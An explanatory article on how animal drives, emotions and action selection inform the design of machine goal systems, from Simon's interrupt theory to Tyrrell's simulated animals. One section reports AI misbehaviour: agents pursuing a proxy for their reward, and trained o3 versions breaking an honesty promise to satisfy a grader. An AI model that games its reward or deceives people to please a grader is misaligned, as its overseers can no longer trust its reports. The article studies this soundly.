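# Human and animal motivation as a design model for machine goal systems

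## How animals are moved to act, and what a designer can borrow

Animal motivation is the set of processes that start, steer and stop an animal's behaviour, such as hunger, thirst, pain, fear, curiosity and care for offspring. Designers of artificial agents have drawn on these processes since at least 1967, when Herbert Simon described emotion as an interrupt, a signal that suspends the current activity so that the organism can deal with something more urgent. Designers hope biology can help them build a workable goal system, meaning the parts of an agent that determine which outcomes it pursues and how it chooses between them. This work is now a small research field. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reviewed 52 papers on emotion in learning agents alone. The research is mostly about controlling behaviour, and it can proceed without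 settling whether any machine feels anything.

### One mouse, one afternoon

When a mouse goes without food overnight, a group of cells in its hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, becomes more active. These cells, called AgRP neurons, respond to hormones that track the body's energy stores. Their activity pushes the mouse to search for food and eat, which refills the stores. Keeping an internal variable near a target value, or set point, is called homeostasis. Hunger is a drive, an internal state that grows with deprivation and pushes the agent towards actions that reduce it.

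A mouse is crossing a floor in search of food when a door slams. It flinches before it can have identified the noise. The flinch is a reflex, a fixed, fast response to a stimulus that runs without deliberation. The mouse then freezes, stops searching for food, and turns its eyes and ears towards the door. It is now in a state of fear, which lasts longer than the reflex. Fear is an emotion in the functional sense, meaning a state that changes what an agent attends to, values and is ready to do, whether or not the agent feels anything.

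Not everyone accepts that usage. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, whose early work mapped fear circuits in rats, now reserves "emotion" for conscious feeling and prefers the terms threat detection and defence responses. Berridge (2018) argues against LeDoux in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, using evidence from people. Thirsty volunteers poured and drank more of a fruit drink after seeing happy faces, flashed too briefly to notice, than after neutral ones. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither kind of face changed the volunteers' ratings of their own mood. A designer can use either vocabulary, since both describe the same change in behaviour.

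A mouse running for cover catches its paw on a piece of wire. A reflex pulls the paw back, but the pain continues. Minsky (2005), in *From Pain to Suffering*, a draft chapter by one of the founders of AI research, writes that pain fixes attention on the injured part, makes it hard to think about anything else, drives the sufferer away from the cause and teaches it not to repeat the mistake. Pain also competes with hunger. Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, identified neurons that carry pain signals to a part of the hypothalamus involved in feeding. Activating these neurons made mice eat less often and reduced their motivation to work for food. Hunger, in turn, dampens the pain of inflammation. Such conflicts can be measured on a shared scale called valence, which is how good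 or bad a state is for the agent, judging by what it seeks and avoids.

A mouse's AgRP neurons fall silent within seconds of the sight or smell of food, often before the first bite, rather than staying active until the meal has restored its energy, as the textbook account predicts. This raises the question of how they drive eating. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) showed that the neurons' effect outlasts their activity. They used light to switch on the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then turned the light off and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after an overnight fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and a half-hour gap between light and food weakened the effect of longer stimulation only modestly.

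So the neurons leave behind a state that outlasts their activity. That activity also reflects more than the body's need for energy. The recordings in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* show it jumping within seconds when food moves out of a mouse's reach, although the need can hardly have changed in that time. An engineer who copies the textbook version of hunger, a single number that rises with need and falls with eating, would miss this effect.

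### Wanting and liking

According to the theory of incentive motivation, hunger works mainly by making food, and the signs of food, more attractive. This theory largely replaced the view, common among psychologists for much of the twentieth century, that a drive is an unpleasant state that pushes an animal to act and reward is the relief of ending it. Berridge collects the experiments that discredited the older view. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where they expected milk to flow straight into the stomach, but ran to one where they could drink it. Removing the need was a weak reward without the taste.

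An animal's attraction to a reward includes both pleasure and the drive to pursue it, and the two can be separated. In the 1980s Berridge believed, like most of the field, that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure pleasure without relying on whether the animal will work for food. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the regions concerned. They never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips normally when given a sweet solution in the mouth. In the reverse experiment, electrodes that promoted dopamine release made rats eat intensely without increasing their pleasure expressions.

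Berridge calls the dopamine-dependent pull "wanting", or incentive salience, and the pleasure reaction "liking". Later studies found the same split in people. Drugs that block dopamine reduce how much people say they want more of a food or drug, but not how much they say they like it.

"Wanting" also responds immediately to the body's state. In another experiment that Berridge recounts, rats learned that the appearance of a metal lever meant a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats sodium-deficient for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it. They had not yet tasted salt in this new state, so they could not have learned that it was now good.

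This matters for design because a machine often uses one quantity for all of this, a learned estimate of how much reward an action will bring. An agent whose estimates change only with new experience would keep avoiding the lever until it happened to taste salt again. The rat's system adapts faster, but it also allows "wanting" to grow without "liking". In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system hypersensitive in vulnerable people while "liking" stays the same or declines, so they intensely pursue something they no longer much enjoy.

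*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents a simpler theory by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls. Genes specify a reward as a goal, and that specification produces both the effort to get the reward and the emotion on receiving it. This may well be right about how evolution sets up goals, but it is harder to reconcile with the findings from dopamine-depleted rats if it means that one brain process produces both the effort and the emotion.

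### Fear and the narrowing of attention

Attention in the control sense is the selection of what an agent processes next. Psychologists commonly distinguish a goal-directed system, which the mouse used while it looked for food, from a stimulus-driven one, which took over when the door slammed. The word means something different in language model engineering. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which "attention" is an arithmetic operation. For each piece of text, the network computes weights over other pieces and uses them to mix in information from those pieces. This operation runs constantly, many times in parallel, and doesn't interrupt other processing, so a network can use it throughout and still lack any means for an urgent event to suspend a task.

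*On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion* summarises research showing that strong desire, anger and fear all narrow what a person takes in. This probably helps an animal catch or escape the object it is intent on. The best-known example is the weapon focus effect. In the original experiment, which *Oculomotor Examination of the Weapon Focus Effect* describes, people watched slides of a crime in which the perpetrator held either a gun or a cheque. Those who saw the gun looked at it more than the others looked at the cheque, and were later worse at describing the perpetrator and picking out the face.

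Later evidence that threats capture attention is mixed. Körner, Faul and Nuthmann (2023), in *Revisiting the role of attention in the “weapon focus effect”*, found that a gun drew more gaze than a phone in slide shows, but on video the weapon made no apparent difference to how long viewers looked at the robber. *Is a knife the same as a plunger?* notes that harmless objects can impair memory to a similar degree if they are out of place. Surprise may therefore explain much of what researchers first attributed to threat. The most consistent evidence comes from anxious people. A meta-analysis of 172 studies, cited in *The influence of physical exercise on attentional bias*, found a bias towards threat in several kinds of anxious groups but not in people without anxiety. The strength of the effect therefore varies between people, and anxiety disorders show that a strong bias can be harmful.

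### What selection rewards and what the animal pursues

A mouse eats because it is hungry, not in order to have descendants. Natural selection favoured hunger because it kept the mouse's ancestors alive long enough to breed. The difference between pursuing food and pursuing reproductive success is easy to miss while the two go together, but it shows when circumstances change. In *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a book chapter on emotion as computation, Hyvärinen observes that people tend to fear snakes and spiders more than cars, even though cars are far more dangerous in a modern city.

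Something similar happens when engineers train machines by reinforcement learning, which means training an agent by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns the number to each situation or action during learning. Engineers can write it by hand, or they can train a second network to predict how a person would rate the agent's behaviour. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, to increase the expected value of the sum

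r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In one common method, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of this sum for every action in every situation. After each step it takes the reward it has just received, adds the discounted estimate for the best action now open to it, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that total.

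As Moerland and colleagues point out, an animal's reward signal comes from its own neurons, not from the outside world. The biological counterpart of a reward function is therefore an innate drive circuit, a largely unlearned mechanism that supplies reward or triggers reflexes.

An agent trained with a reward may learn to pursue something other than that reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game called CoinRun. Only the coin earned reward, and during training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway, dodging obstacles as competently as before. They had learned to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward during training. The researchers compare this to human evolution, which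 produced people who care more about food and love than about maximising their number of descendants. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) generalises the point, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts litter in a bin, the robot becomes better at recognising litter and more inclined to bin it, but this need not make it care about the button. Turner therefore doubts that trained agents will usually end up wireheading, or stimulating their own success signal instead of achieving what the signal was meant to track.

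Turner allowed that some agents might come to pursue reward, and there is now evidence that this can happen. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the automatic grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The results don't establish whether the model values the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, but they do show that an agent's goal can shift towards the reward process as training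 continues. A designer therefore has to find out what a trained agent pursues and can't infer it from the reward function alone.

### Three things an analogy can claim

Someone who justifies a design by citing an animal may mean that the machine faces the same problem, that it should use the same mechanism, or that it will behave the same way. People easily confuse these claims, and each needs a different kind of support.

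Whether a machine faces the same problem depends on its circumstances. Hyvärinen recommends withdrawal reflexes even for fairly simple robots, because an agent learning self-preservation by trial and error discovers that a situation is lethal only when it is too late. This reasoning applies to an expensive robot with one body, but much less to a program that its operators can restore from a backup.

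Although hunger and thirst pose much the same problem for a mouse, they can work through different mechanisms. Chen and colleagues found that stimulating hunger neurons had a lasting after-effect, but when they stimulated thirst neurons for an hour before offering water, the mice drank no more than usual. Managing a robot's battery may therefore call for a third mechanism. The useful test is to compare an agent that uses the borrowed mechanism with one that uses a good conventional alternative.

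The claim about behaviour is a prediction, and often the riskiest of the three, because people rely on it when they expect a machine with something like fear to be careful, or one with something like parental care to be kind. Testing it means watching the machine in conditions that differ from its training. On the original CoinRun levels, for example, an agent that pursues coins is very hard to tell apart from one that just runs to the right.

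## Emotion as an interrupt: Herbert Simon's 1967 proposal

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, based his account of emotion on a problem he thought people and programs share. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) describes a processor that does one thing at a time but has to serve an organism with many needs, in an environment where threats and opportunities arise without warning.

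Simon was responding to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had argued in 1963 that human thinking differs from any existing or planned program in three ways: it belongs to a long process of growth, it never quite loses its connection with feeling, and it nearly always serves several motives at once. Simon agreed that human thinking differed in these ways from the programs of the day, most of which seemed to pursue a single top-level goal. He left growth for another paper, but replied that programs already had rudimentary versions of the mechanisms they needed for feeling and multiple motives.

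### Stopping, waiting and combining goals

Simon had in mind programs organized as hierarchies of subroutines. "Walk to the 1400 block" calls "walk the length of a block", which calls "step with left foot", so every step serves the top-level goal. Simon thought human thinking is serial in much the same way. In a tenth of a second, about the time of the simplest reflex, a person can work on only about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words.

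Each subroutine needs a rule for when to stop and hand control back, or one goal would occupy the processor indefinitely. Simon lists four such rules. A chess program may stop because it has achieved its goal, checkmate. It may stop because it has found something good enough, such as a move that wins at least a pawn, which Simon calls satisficing. It may stop out of "impatience", when its time is up, and take the best move found so far. Or it may stop out of "discouragement", when every method in a certain set has failed.

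With these rules, a serial processor can serve many needs by queuing them. An organism that gets hungry while it is busy finishes the current job and then looks for food. For needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, it can set aside a fixed part of each cycle. Queuing works if all the needs together take up a small part of the available time and the organism feels each one early enough. Hunger has to start well before the body's stores run out, and how early depends on how long it usually takes to find food.

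A single goal can also include several criteria. Simon's example is a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork. One could equally say that his goal is to satisfy his hunger or to dine in his dinner jacket, because he stops only when he has met all the conditions. Chess programs of the time already weighed piece safety, control of the centre and the opponent's mobility when choosing a move. Simon concluded that programs looked single-minded largely because programmers had given them oversimplified criteria.

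### When a need can't wait

A queue fails when a goal has a deadline, since a new goal has to wait until the current program ends. Simon therefore adds an interrupt system that monitors for urgent conditions more or less continuously while the main task runs. The monitoring can run in parallel, or a single processor can switch rapidly between it and the main task. The system must also be able to set the current task aside, after which the organism may resume the task or drop it. EPAM, an early program that modelled rote learning, did this on a small scale: it could interrupt its learning when a new syllable appeared on the apparatus.

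According to Simon, interrupts serve three kinds of urgent need in people. Some come from outside, as when a loud noise warns of danger. Others come from the body, usually because it is about to run out of something it needs. The rest come from memory, when one thought leads to another that arouses anxiety even though nothing in the surroundings has changed.

For hunger and thirst, Simon proposes that each drive rises with the hours of deprivation and interrupts when it crosses a threshold. The drive with the smaller store generally rises faster. He gives no numbers, but suppose an animal's body holds enough water for 20 hours and enough food for 50. Let each drive equal the fraction of its store used, so that thirst rises by 0.05 an hour and hunger by 0.02, and the animal dies if either reaches 1. Finding water takes up to 4 hours, so thirst has to interrupt by hour 16, at 0.80. Finding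 food takes up to 15 hours, so hunger has to interrupt by hour 35, at 0.70. The animal starts with full stores and a burrow that will take 40 hours to dig.

| Hour | Thirst | Hunger | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Digging starts |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.32 | Thirst interrupts the digging |
| 18 | 0 | 0.36 | The animal has drunk and goes back to digging |
| 34 | 0.80 | 0.68 | Thirst interrupts again |
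| 35 | 0.85 | 0.70 | Hunger crosses its threshold during the search for water |
| 36 | 0 | 0.72 | The animal has drunk and starts looking for food |

With only a queue, the animal would have kept digging until it died of thirst at hour 20. The interrupts prevent that, but there is a new difficulty at hour 35. If the latest alarm always wins, the animal gives up its search for water with 3 hours of water left, and goes after food that may take 15 hours to find. It has to compare the two needs, for instance by how much time each one leaves, and a separate threshold for each drive doesn't do that. (Researchers later compared several designs for choosing between needs, using simulated creatures.)

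Even an animal that sensibly drinks first could still starve, because it starts looking for food at hour 36, with 14 hours of food left and a search that may take 15. The hunger threshold was safe only for an animal with no other needs. Hunger would have to interrupt at hour 31, at a level of 0.62, to leave time for a 4-hour trip to water.

### What Simon meant by emotion

Simon linked much of what people call emotional behaviour to this interrupt system. A sudden, intense stimulus replaces the current goals with new ones. It also produces feelings and arouses the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and other bodily functions. Simon's theory is about the change of goals. He assumed that the feelings come from the bodily arousal, and he cited evidence that the arousal results from the change in the brain rather than causing it. Animals still show normal emotional behaviour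 after experimenters destroy much of the connection between the brain and the autonomic system.

Simon's evidence that the brain contains such an interrupt was less direct. He relied on everyday experience and on the finding that sudden stimuli disrupt the brain's electrical rhythms, which also fits other explanations. He also accepted that the theory probably doesn't cover every emotion. For example, someone moved by music may be strongly aroused without having been interrupted.

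In Simon's account, interruption is mostly useful, and it can trigger responses far more elaborate than a startle. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft, for example, carries out a long series of purposeful actions. The system breaks down when a stimulus is both intense and persistent, because the stimulus keeps interrupting the response it triggered, and the organism never manages an organised reaction to the original danger.

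Practice reduces interruption in two ways. A beginner on a bicycle who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road, but with experience develops a single program that covers both talking and balancing. The rider also learns to respond to an interruption without overcorrecting and causing another. Emotion should therefore be strongest in unfamiliar situations. Simon used this to explain why dealing with other people is so emotional, since they are the least predictable part of most people's surroundings. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict what they will do. Learning can also make responses worse, since an organism that fails to meet an urgent need and suffers for it may respond more hastily the next time.

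Simon's view of reward differs from the one behind reinforcement learning. He thought motivation affects learning only by controlling attention. An organism learns about whatever it is attending to, as long as it can see the results of its actions. In his account, reward and punishment set and replace goals. So a hungry rat in a maze can learn where it gets an electric shock, though this has nothing to do with finding food. Simon predicted that a hungrier rat would be harder to interrupt and would learn less about the shock. A designer who strengthens an agent's drive may therefore make it pursue its goal harder but notice less of everything else.

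### Insistence, filters and perturbance

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman and his colleague Monica Croucher applied Simon's idea to machines. In *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), they argued that when something fulfils or violates one motive, even in imagination, it can disturb the processes that other motives have started. Explaining emotion therefore requires a theory of the mind's whole architecture, meaning its parts and how they connect. They also argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that detect urgent events quickly, and that these mechanisms make emotional states possible as a side effect. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, complains that many readers misread the 1981 title as a claim that robots need emotions.

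A fast detector can do only a little analysis of what it detects. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, divide the work into two stages. When a motive arises, the agent quickly assigns it a level of "insistence", a rough estimate of its importance and urgency. A filter then blocks motives whose insistence is below a threshold, which rises when the agent is busy with something important. Suppose a robot that is low on energy finds a rare source of it while under attack by another robot. The opportunity may never reach its planning system, because the attack has raised the threshold too high.

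Motives that pass the filter can get a slower assessment of their importance, urgency, cost and opportunity. Urgency doesn't always rise steadily with time. The goal of catching a five o'clock train expires at five, a late essay may lose five points a day, and the urgency of planting seeds comes and goes with the seasons. Beaudoin and Sloman also doubt that an agent can always rank its motives on one scale. A person may know which of two plans is better for their health and which is better for their friendships without having a common unit for health and friendship. A reward function requires such a unit because it turns everything into a single number.

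To test these ideas, they designed a simulated nursery in which a robot "nursemaid" looks after robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery, get ill, or start hitting each other if they are too crowded. The nursemaid can't move. It gets reports from simple robot nannies and sends them instructions, but it can't deal with every report. The infirmary can reasonably take only three babies at a time. Events continue while the nursemaid plans, so a careful decision may come too late. In 1991 the nursery was still a proposal, and Beaudoin was writing the program.

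Any filter that relies on quick estimates will make mistakes. An agent may consider and reject a motive, yet the motive keeps getting through the filter and taking up its attention. In 1994 Luc Beaudoin named this state "perturbance", partly to avoid arguments about what the word "emotion" should mean. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, give grief and infatuation as examples. In both, thoughts of one person keep returning, sometimes for months, however firmly the sufferer decides to think about something else. A tune stuck in the head is an extreme case, because it can be very insistent without being at all important or urgent.

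In Simon's account, breakdown requires a stimulus that keeps interrupting, whereas perturbance can persist without any new event. Beaudoin and colleagues compare perturbance to "thrashing", which happens when an operating system has too many tasks for its resources and spends much of its time switching between them. Thrashing is an unintended result of features that the designers wanted.

### How sensitive should the alarm be?

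Hyvärinen's *Emotions and desires as interrupts* also starts from Simon and treats emotions as alarms. An agent usually does better if it commits to one plan than if it keeps changing plans, and interrupts let it drop the plan when something important happens. Hyvärinen regards physical pain as the most basic interrupt and includes sudden strong desire, since an unexpected chance of reward can also be a good reason to stop what one is doing. Interrupts have to be largely outside deliberate control because they often need to stop deliberate activity. Someone who could turn off fear at will might do so because it is unpleasant, and so ignore a real danger.

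The difficult part is setting the interrupt's sensitivity. Hyvärinen uses the example of a burglar alarm. If its designer rewards it only for detecting burglars, it will ring at the slightest hint of one and wake the household every night. If the designer gives it a very large reward for avoiding false alarms, it will never ring.

A simple version of the calculation shows where the balance lies. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a burglar is there, M the cost of missing a burglar, and F the cost of a false alarm. Ringing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and silence has an expected cost of pM, so the alarm should ring when

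p > F / (F + M).

If missing a burglar is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should ring whenever the probability of a burglar is above 1%. Most of its alarms may then be false even though the setting is correct. How bad each error is varies between households and over time, so no single setting is best for everyone. A robot that often reacts to dangers that aren't there may likewise have a well-chosen threshold, and its designer can't tell without estimating how bad it would be to miss a real one.

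### A component to build, or a by-product?

Sloman and Beaudoin treat emotional states as by-products of mechanisms that an agent needs for other reasons. Other researchers think emotion has its own function and that designers should build it in. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, describe the mind as a collection of semi-independent processors. These processors exchange signals with detailed content, but also cruder emotion signals that spread through the whole system and put it into one of about five modes, corresponding to happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger and disgust.

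In this theory, each mode is tied to a particular turning point in a plan. When something blocks a plan, anger makes the agent try harder or attack. When a major plan fails, sadness makes it do nothing or look for a new plan. The signal works fast because no central process has to reason about what to do, and the mode then lasts for a while. An interrupt alone would explain why someone alone in a house is frightened when they hear a door open, but not why they stay watchful afterward.

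Beaudoin and Sloman object that people revise their plans all day without becoming emotional, and can change even very important plans coldly. A turning point in a plan is therefore not enough to produce an emotion, and the theory has to explain what else is needed.

Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), a group at IBM, make a broader case for an emotion component in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*. They argue that without a general emotion mechanism, designers would have to anticipate every conflict between processes and specify a response to each. In their design, Joshua Blue, emotion constantly influences all mental activity. They suggest that two quantities, valence and arousal, are enough for emotion to influence behaviour automatically if both are closely linked to the system's other processes. Attention narrows as arousal rises. To regulate its own emotions, the system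 would also need a way to sense them and a motive to avoid emotional pain. They also cite experiments in which a good mood helped people learn and solve problems, a benefit that alarms and resource conflicts don't explain well.

Alvarado and colleagues add that living organisms were the only complete intelligent systems, so a design that departed from biology might not work as well. That argument has weakened since 2002, because engineers have built very capable language models without designing an emotion component into them.

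The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues that intelligence requires emotion because damage to the frontal lobes impairs both. Sloman replies that the two may instead depend on a shared mechanism. He also thinks the claim owes much of its appeal to a vague definition of emotion. Intelligent action obviously requires emotion if the word covers every goal and preference, but if it means one part of the mind disrupting another, emotion often interferes with intelligent action.

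The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Analysis of a model of emotions*, a critique of an early emotion program called ACRES, observes that both expect emotions to arise during some other task, since being emotional can hardly be all a program does. Both also accept that an agent needs some way to notice urgent events and change course. They still disagree about whether such an agent would do better with an added mechanism that puts the whole system into a mode. One could test this by building the agent with and without the mechanism and having both versions run the same nursery.

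Even if a mode-setting mechanism turns out to help, Sloman's position implies that a designer can't rule out emotional states just by leaving emotion out of the design. If an agent has several motives and a quick, fallible filter, an insistent motive may disrupt its planning, so its designer should test for this as for any other fault.

### When many processes run at once

Simon's theory assumes a processor that does one thing at a time, whereas modern hardware runs many processes in parallel. Simon anticipated this objection and argued that parallel components need a coordinator, which will itself be serial. When two components use each other's latest results, each has to keep track of how recent those results are, and the more often the two interact, the more precise their timing has to be. His example is patting one's head while rubbing one's stomach, which takes a single supervising program.

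Later work casts doubt on the last step of that argument. *Rendering information processing models of cognition and affect computationally explicit* (Barnard and Bowman, 2003) presents a working model in which control is distributed rather than central. The model reproduces the attentional blink, in which people who spot one target in a rapid stream of items often miss a second one that follows closely. So a limit on attention need not come from a central processor, although reproducing one laboratory effect does not show that distributed control could run a whole agent. Oatley and Johnson-Laird's modes would also let many processors change priorities together without a central decision.

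Adding processors doesn't remove all of an agent's limits. Beaudoin and Sloman note that an agent can't be in two places at once, never knows everything about its surroundings, and faces events that happen too fast to consider fully. With a thousand processors, the animal in the example could plan routes to food and water at the same time, but it could still follow only one of them. A program that can copy itself has more freedom, but its copies may still compete for the same budget or make conflicting changes to the same file. Faster hardware reduces the number of events that happen too fast to think about, which is part of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 case against copying human instincts into machines.

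Parallel processing undermines the idea that an emotion always stops the current task. Beaudoin and colleagues point out that an insistent motive may use up some of an agent's capacity while planning for another goal continues. That planning may become slower, more cautious or less abstract. Someone who looks only for abandoned tasks in such an agent would miss much of the effect. They would also need to check whether the work that continued had become slower or worse.

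## Choosing between needs: models of animal behaviour in simulated creatures

A thirsty animal that spots a predator beside the only water hole can drink, run or keep still, but only one at a time. Prescott, Bryson and Seth call the task of resolving such conflicts "action selection", or deciding what to do next. Simon's separate thresholds do not resolve these conflicts or account for actions that would serve two needs at once.

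By 1990, animal behaviour researchers and robot builders had proposed several methods for choosing between needs, but nobody had a good way to compare them. In his University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, Toby Tyrrell (1993) used rival methods to control the same simulated animal and counted how often it mated under each.

### Drives, reservoirs and hierarchies

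The simplest scheme, which psychologists associate with Clark Hull, calculates a strength for each drive, and the animal takes whatever action best serves the strongest one. If strength depends only on what the body lacks, the animal dithers. Suppose it is equally short of food and water and stands between a bush and a stream. It eats a little, which leaves thirst slightly stronger than hunger, so it walks to the stream. After a few sips hunger is stronger and it walks back, so it spends most of its day walking rather than eating or drinking.

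Tyrrell cured this by letting the sight or memory of water strengthen thirst:

thirst = 0.95 × (deficit + deficit × cue)

In this crude version of incentive motivation, the cue runs from 0, when the animal knows of no water, to about 1, when it is standing in some. Reaching the stream therefore nearly doubles thirst. If hunger follows the same rule and the animal knows of no food, it keeps drinking until its water deficit is about half its food deficit. An animal with no water deficit ignores the stream, while one with a large deficit searches for water even when none is in sight.

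Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural conditions, proposed a different model in 1950. In it, each drive is a tank that fills steadily from a tap, and a spring holds the outlet valve shut. An outside stimulus, such as a rival, acts like a weight that pulls on the valve. When the weight and the water pressure together overcome the spring, the tank drains and the animal performs the behaviour. As the tank fills, a weaker stimulus is enough, and eventually none is needed. Lorenz wanted to explain "vacuum activity", as when a cat that has had nothing to hunt for a long time stalks with no prey present.

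Niko Tinbergen, another founder of the field, arranged instincts in a hierarchy, with broad ones such as reproduction at the top, narrower ones such as fighting below them, and single acts at the bottom. Motivation flows downwards, but a gate blocks each instinct until the right stimulus opens it. For a male stickleback, another male entering its territory might open the gate to fighting. Instincts on the same level suppress one another, so usually only one branch is active. Tinbergen's account was too vague to program directly, and Tyrrell tested a general version in which one option wins at every level.

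### Layers and networks

Rodney Brooks objected to robots that passed everything they sensed through a central model and planner. In Brooks's 1986 subsumption architecture, each layer connects its own sensing to its own actions. One layer avoids objects, another wanders and another explores. A higher layer can block or replace a lower layer's output. This resembles the suppression in Tinbergen's hierarchy, except that all of Brooks's layers run all the time. Tyrrell left the architecture out of the tests because it is a way of wiring up a controller and doesn't specify how to weigh hunger against thirst. A programmer could use it to build almost any of the other schemes.

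In a series of papers beginning in 1989, Pattie Maes described a network without levels. Each possible behaviour is a node with a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, and lists of the conditions it tends to bring about or undo. The animal's perceptions add activation to the nodes that suit the situation, and its motives add activation to the nodes that would satisfy them. If thirst activates "drink" but there is no water here, "drink" passes activation to "approach water", which could make drinking possible. Nodes that would undo each other's conditions inhibit each other. The process repeats, with a gradually falling threshold, until a node that can run has enough activation. The animal then performs that behaviour.

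The roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton proposed the last scheme in 1989. It is also a hierarchy, but no branch shuts down the others. Every drive passes its preferences down through the levels, and only the actions at the bottom compete. Tyrrell calls this a free-flow hierarchy.

### The simulated animal and its scores

Tyrrell's world is a grid of 25 by 25 squares in which a day lasts 500 steps and no animal lives beyond ten days. The animal is male and has 35 actions to choose from. It must solve 14 problems, including finding food and water, keeping its temperature steady, grooming, avoiding two kinds of predator, and getting back to its den before dark. Some of the fruit is poisonous. The animal often misperceives things and may flee from a predator that isn't there. It also loses track of its own position as it travels.

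The score is the number of matings in a lifetime, so survival counts only because a dead animal can't mate. None of the schemes learns, partly because Tyrrell expected learning about predators by trial and error to be fatal.

Luck has a large effect on how often a simulated animal mates in any one life. The best scheme averaged about 8 matings in the standard world, with a standard deviation of about 7. Tyrrell therefore ran each scheme roughly 1,650 times in the standard world and as many times in each of three variants that changed how the animal perceives, navigates or moves.

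| Scheme | Standard | Changed perception | Changed navigation | Changed movement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy, extended by Tyrrell | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Hierarchy with a winner at each level | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's reservoirs | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

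Lorenz's reservoirs did badly because the pressure in a tank depends on the past as well as on present need. In Tyrrell's version, each step added 2.2 times the food deficit to the hunger tank. An animal with a steady deficit of 0.1 builds up a pressure of 22 in 100 steps. One with a deficit of 0.5 reaches the same pressure in 20 steps, so the two then count as equally motivated, although the second is five times as short of food. The scheme did produce long unbroken sequences of behaviour, which made the animal look purposeful. It also explains why real cats stalk when there is no prey, but it may still be a poor way to choose between an animal's needs.

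Maes's network could make an animal walk away from food at its feet towards water some way off. "Drink" can't run until the animal reaches the water, so it excites "approach water", which excites "drink" in return, and the activation of both grows with every cycle. "Eat" can run at once, so its activation doesn't build up in this way. If the choice takes more than a few cycles, the animal leaves the food. Tyrrell tried many settings and concluded that the fault lay in how the network routes motivation to preparatory actions, not in the tuning. Maes had reported good results on problems that were more like planning, where fewer goals compete.

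### Why it can pay to decide late

The plain drive model and the hierarchy with a winner at each level scored almost the same, so arranging behaviour in levels doesn't seem to help by itself. Unlike the other two, the free-flow hierarchy kept the preferences of every drive until the final choice of action.

In this example, an animal can see grain to the north, a pond to the east, and a fruit tree beside a stream to the north-east. The invented numbers below show how strongly each drive favours each move.

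| Move | Hunger | Thirst | Sum | Halfway between the sum and the larger preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| East | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| North-east | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

If the drives compete first, hunger wins and the animal goes north, because thirst no longer has any influence. The animal goes north-east if both sets of preferences reach the final choice, since that direction is second best for each drive but best for the two together. This second arrangement also handles dangers well. A nearby cliff rules out only one direction, but an animal controlled entirely by "avoid the cliff" will move directly away from it, even if there is food to one side.

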